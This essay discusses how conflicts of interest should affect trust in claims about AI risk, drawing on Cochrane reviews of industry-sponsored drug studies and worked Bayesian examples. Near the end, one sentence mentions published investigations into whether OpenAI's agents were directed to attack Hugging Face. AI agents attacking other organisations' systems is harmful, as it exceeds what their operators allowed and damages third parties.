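A person's interests matter most when we have to take their word for something. Suppose a public relations firm pays a man to call AI safe, and he would say so whether or not it was true. His statement is then no evidence either way about whether AI is safe. It would also be a mistake to become more afraid after hearing him, unless the payment itself is evidence of something, for instance that his client has bad news to hide.

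If a company with a huge budget and a strong motive to defend its product well still offers a bad argument, perhaps no good one exists. This inference is stronger when the argument appears in a legal brief or technical report than when it appears in an advertisement. Political consultants choose an ad's words because voters respond to them, so a silly ad is little evidence about the best argument on that side.

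### How much sponsorship shifts medical research

Nobody has measured how far money shifts conclusions about AI risk, but researchers have studied the question in medicine for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) is the standard review, from Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

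Favorable results on whether a product worked were 1.27 times as common in the industry's studies as in independent ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favorable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favorable results and the same number had favorable conclusions, we would expect about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies to have favorable results and about 80 to have favorable conclusions.

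The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as fairly as the others, and their blinding was better. A careful reader could therefore find no obvious fault in a study whose result was biased. A company might, for example, compare its drug with an unusually low dose of a competitor's. The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, which a reader can check.

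Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The comparisons are also observational, so part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as companies paying to test the products most likely to succeed. There was too little evidence on reported harms to show a difference in either direction.

An example shows how much a reader should discount a sponsored study. Suppose half of all new drugs work. Results are favorable in independent studies of 80 percent of the drugs that work and 40 percent of those that don't, or 60 percent overall. In sponsored studies, the figures are 90 percent and 62 percent, or 76 percent overall. A favorable independent study then raises the chance that a drug works from 50 percent to 67 percent, while a favorable sponsored study is weaker evidence and raises it to 59 percent. An unfavorable result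 is slightly stronger evidence when the manufacturer paid for the study, since it lowers the chance to 21 percent instead of 25 percent. Only the ratio of 76 to 60 comes from measured data. I assumed the other figures, and different ones would change the size of the discount.

These ratios can't simply be applied to AI commentary. A drug trial has a written protocol, and regulators may inspect its data. A newspaper column has neither safeguard, so money might shift its conclusions further, and it is harder to tell what an unbiased column would have concluded. The advice on how to read such work does carry over. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) suggests relying mainly on reviews whose authors have no financial conflicts. When there are none, it advises readers to examine the methods critically and treat the conclusions with skepticism,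 but it doesn't advise them to assume that the opposite is true.

### Interests that no filing records

Many commentators on AI take no money from companies or foundations but still have something to lose by changing their minds. Ed Zitron has newsletter subscribers to keep, and Adam Becker, Yudkowsky and Soares have books to sell.

Suppose a writer has 5,000 subscribers who each pay $8 a month, or $480,000 a year in total. Most of them signed up because they like hearing that AI is overhyped. If the writer announces that the danger is real and a fifth of them leave, the writer loses $96,000 a year. A writer whose subscribers want to hear about the coming catastrophe would face the same loss for announcing that it was unlikely. This can influence even an honest writer, who can easily put off reading evidence that could lose them subscribers.

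Reputation can have the same effect without any money. LeCun and Hinton have both defended their views of AI risk to millions of people, and either would find it embarrassing to admit a mistake. Friendship matters too, since a safety researcher whose friends all expect a catastrophe might lose some of them by disagreeing, and a startup founder might lose friends by starting to support a pause.

These interests are harder to trace than donations, and so common that excluding everyone who has one would leave almost nobody to listen to. They can also encourage people to break with an established position as well as defend it. A scientist can become famous by overturning a popular belief, and a columnist who dramatically changes his mind may gain more readers than he loses.

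### The same claim from two speakers

Suppose two people say that a proposed AI law would cost a typical ten-person startup more than $100,000 a year. One is a retired accountant with no stake in the law, and the other is a spokesman for a group funded by AI investors. Before hearing either, a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

If the reader can't check the claim, who is speaking matters a great deal. Suppose the accountant would make the claim 70 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from her should raise the reader's estimate that it is true from 50 percent to about 88. The spokesman would make it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to about 54. If he hides who pays him, the reader may treat him like the accountant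 and raise the estimate to about 88 percent when the evidence supports only 54.

Now suppose the reader can check the bill. If it exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does, the claim is almost certainly false. If it requires every developer, however small, to pay for an expensive yearly audit, the claim is probably true. Once the reader has checked the text and the likely price of an audit, it hardly matters whether the claim came from the independent accountant or the salaried spokesman.

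A reader can check whether anyone told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, because investigators published an account of it. Few people can check what an unreleased model does inside a company, and nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2060. When readers have to take a claim on trust, the most useful speakers are those who would gain by saying something else. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic before he had earned any shares there, though he still owned some in OpenAI. A company that sold protection against rogue AI agents would offer similar evidence for the other side if it told its customers they didn't need it.
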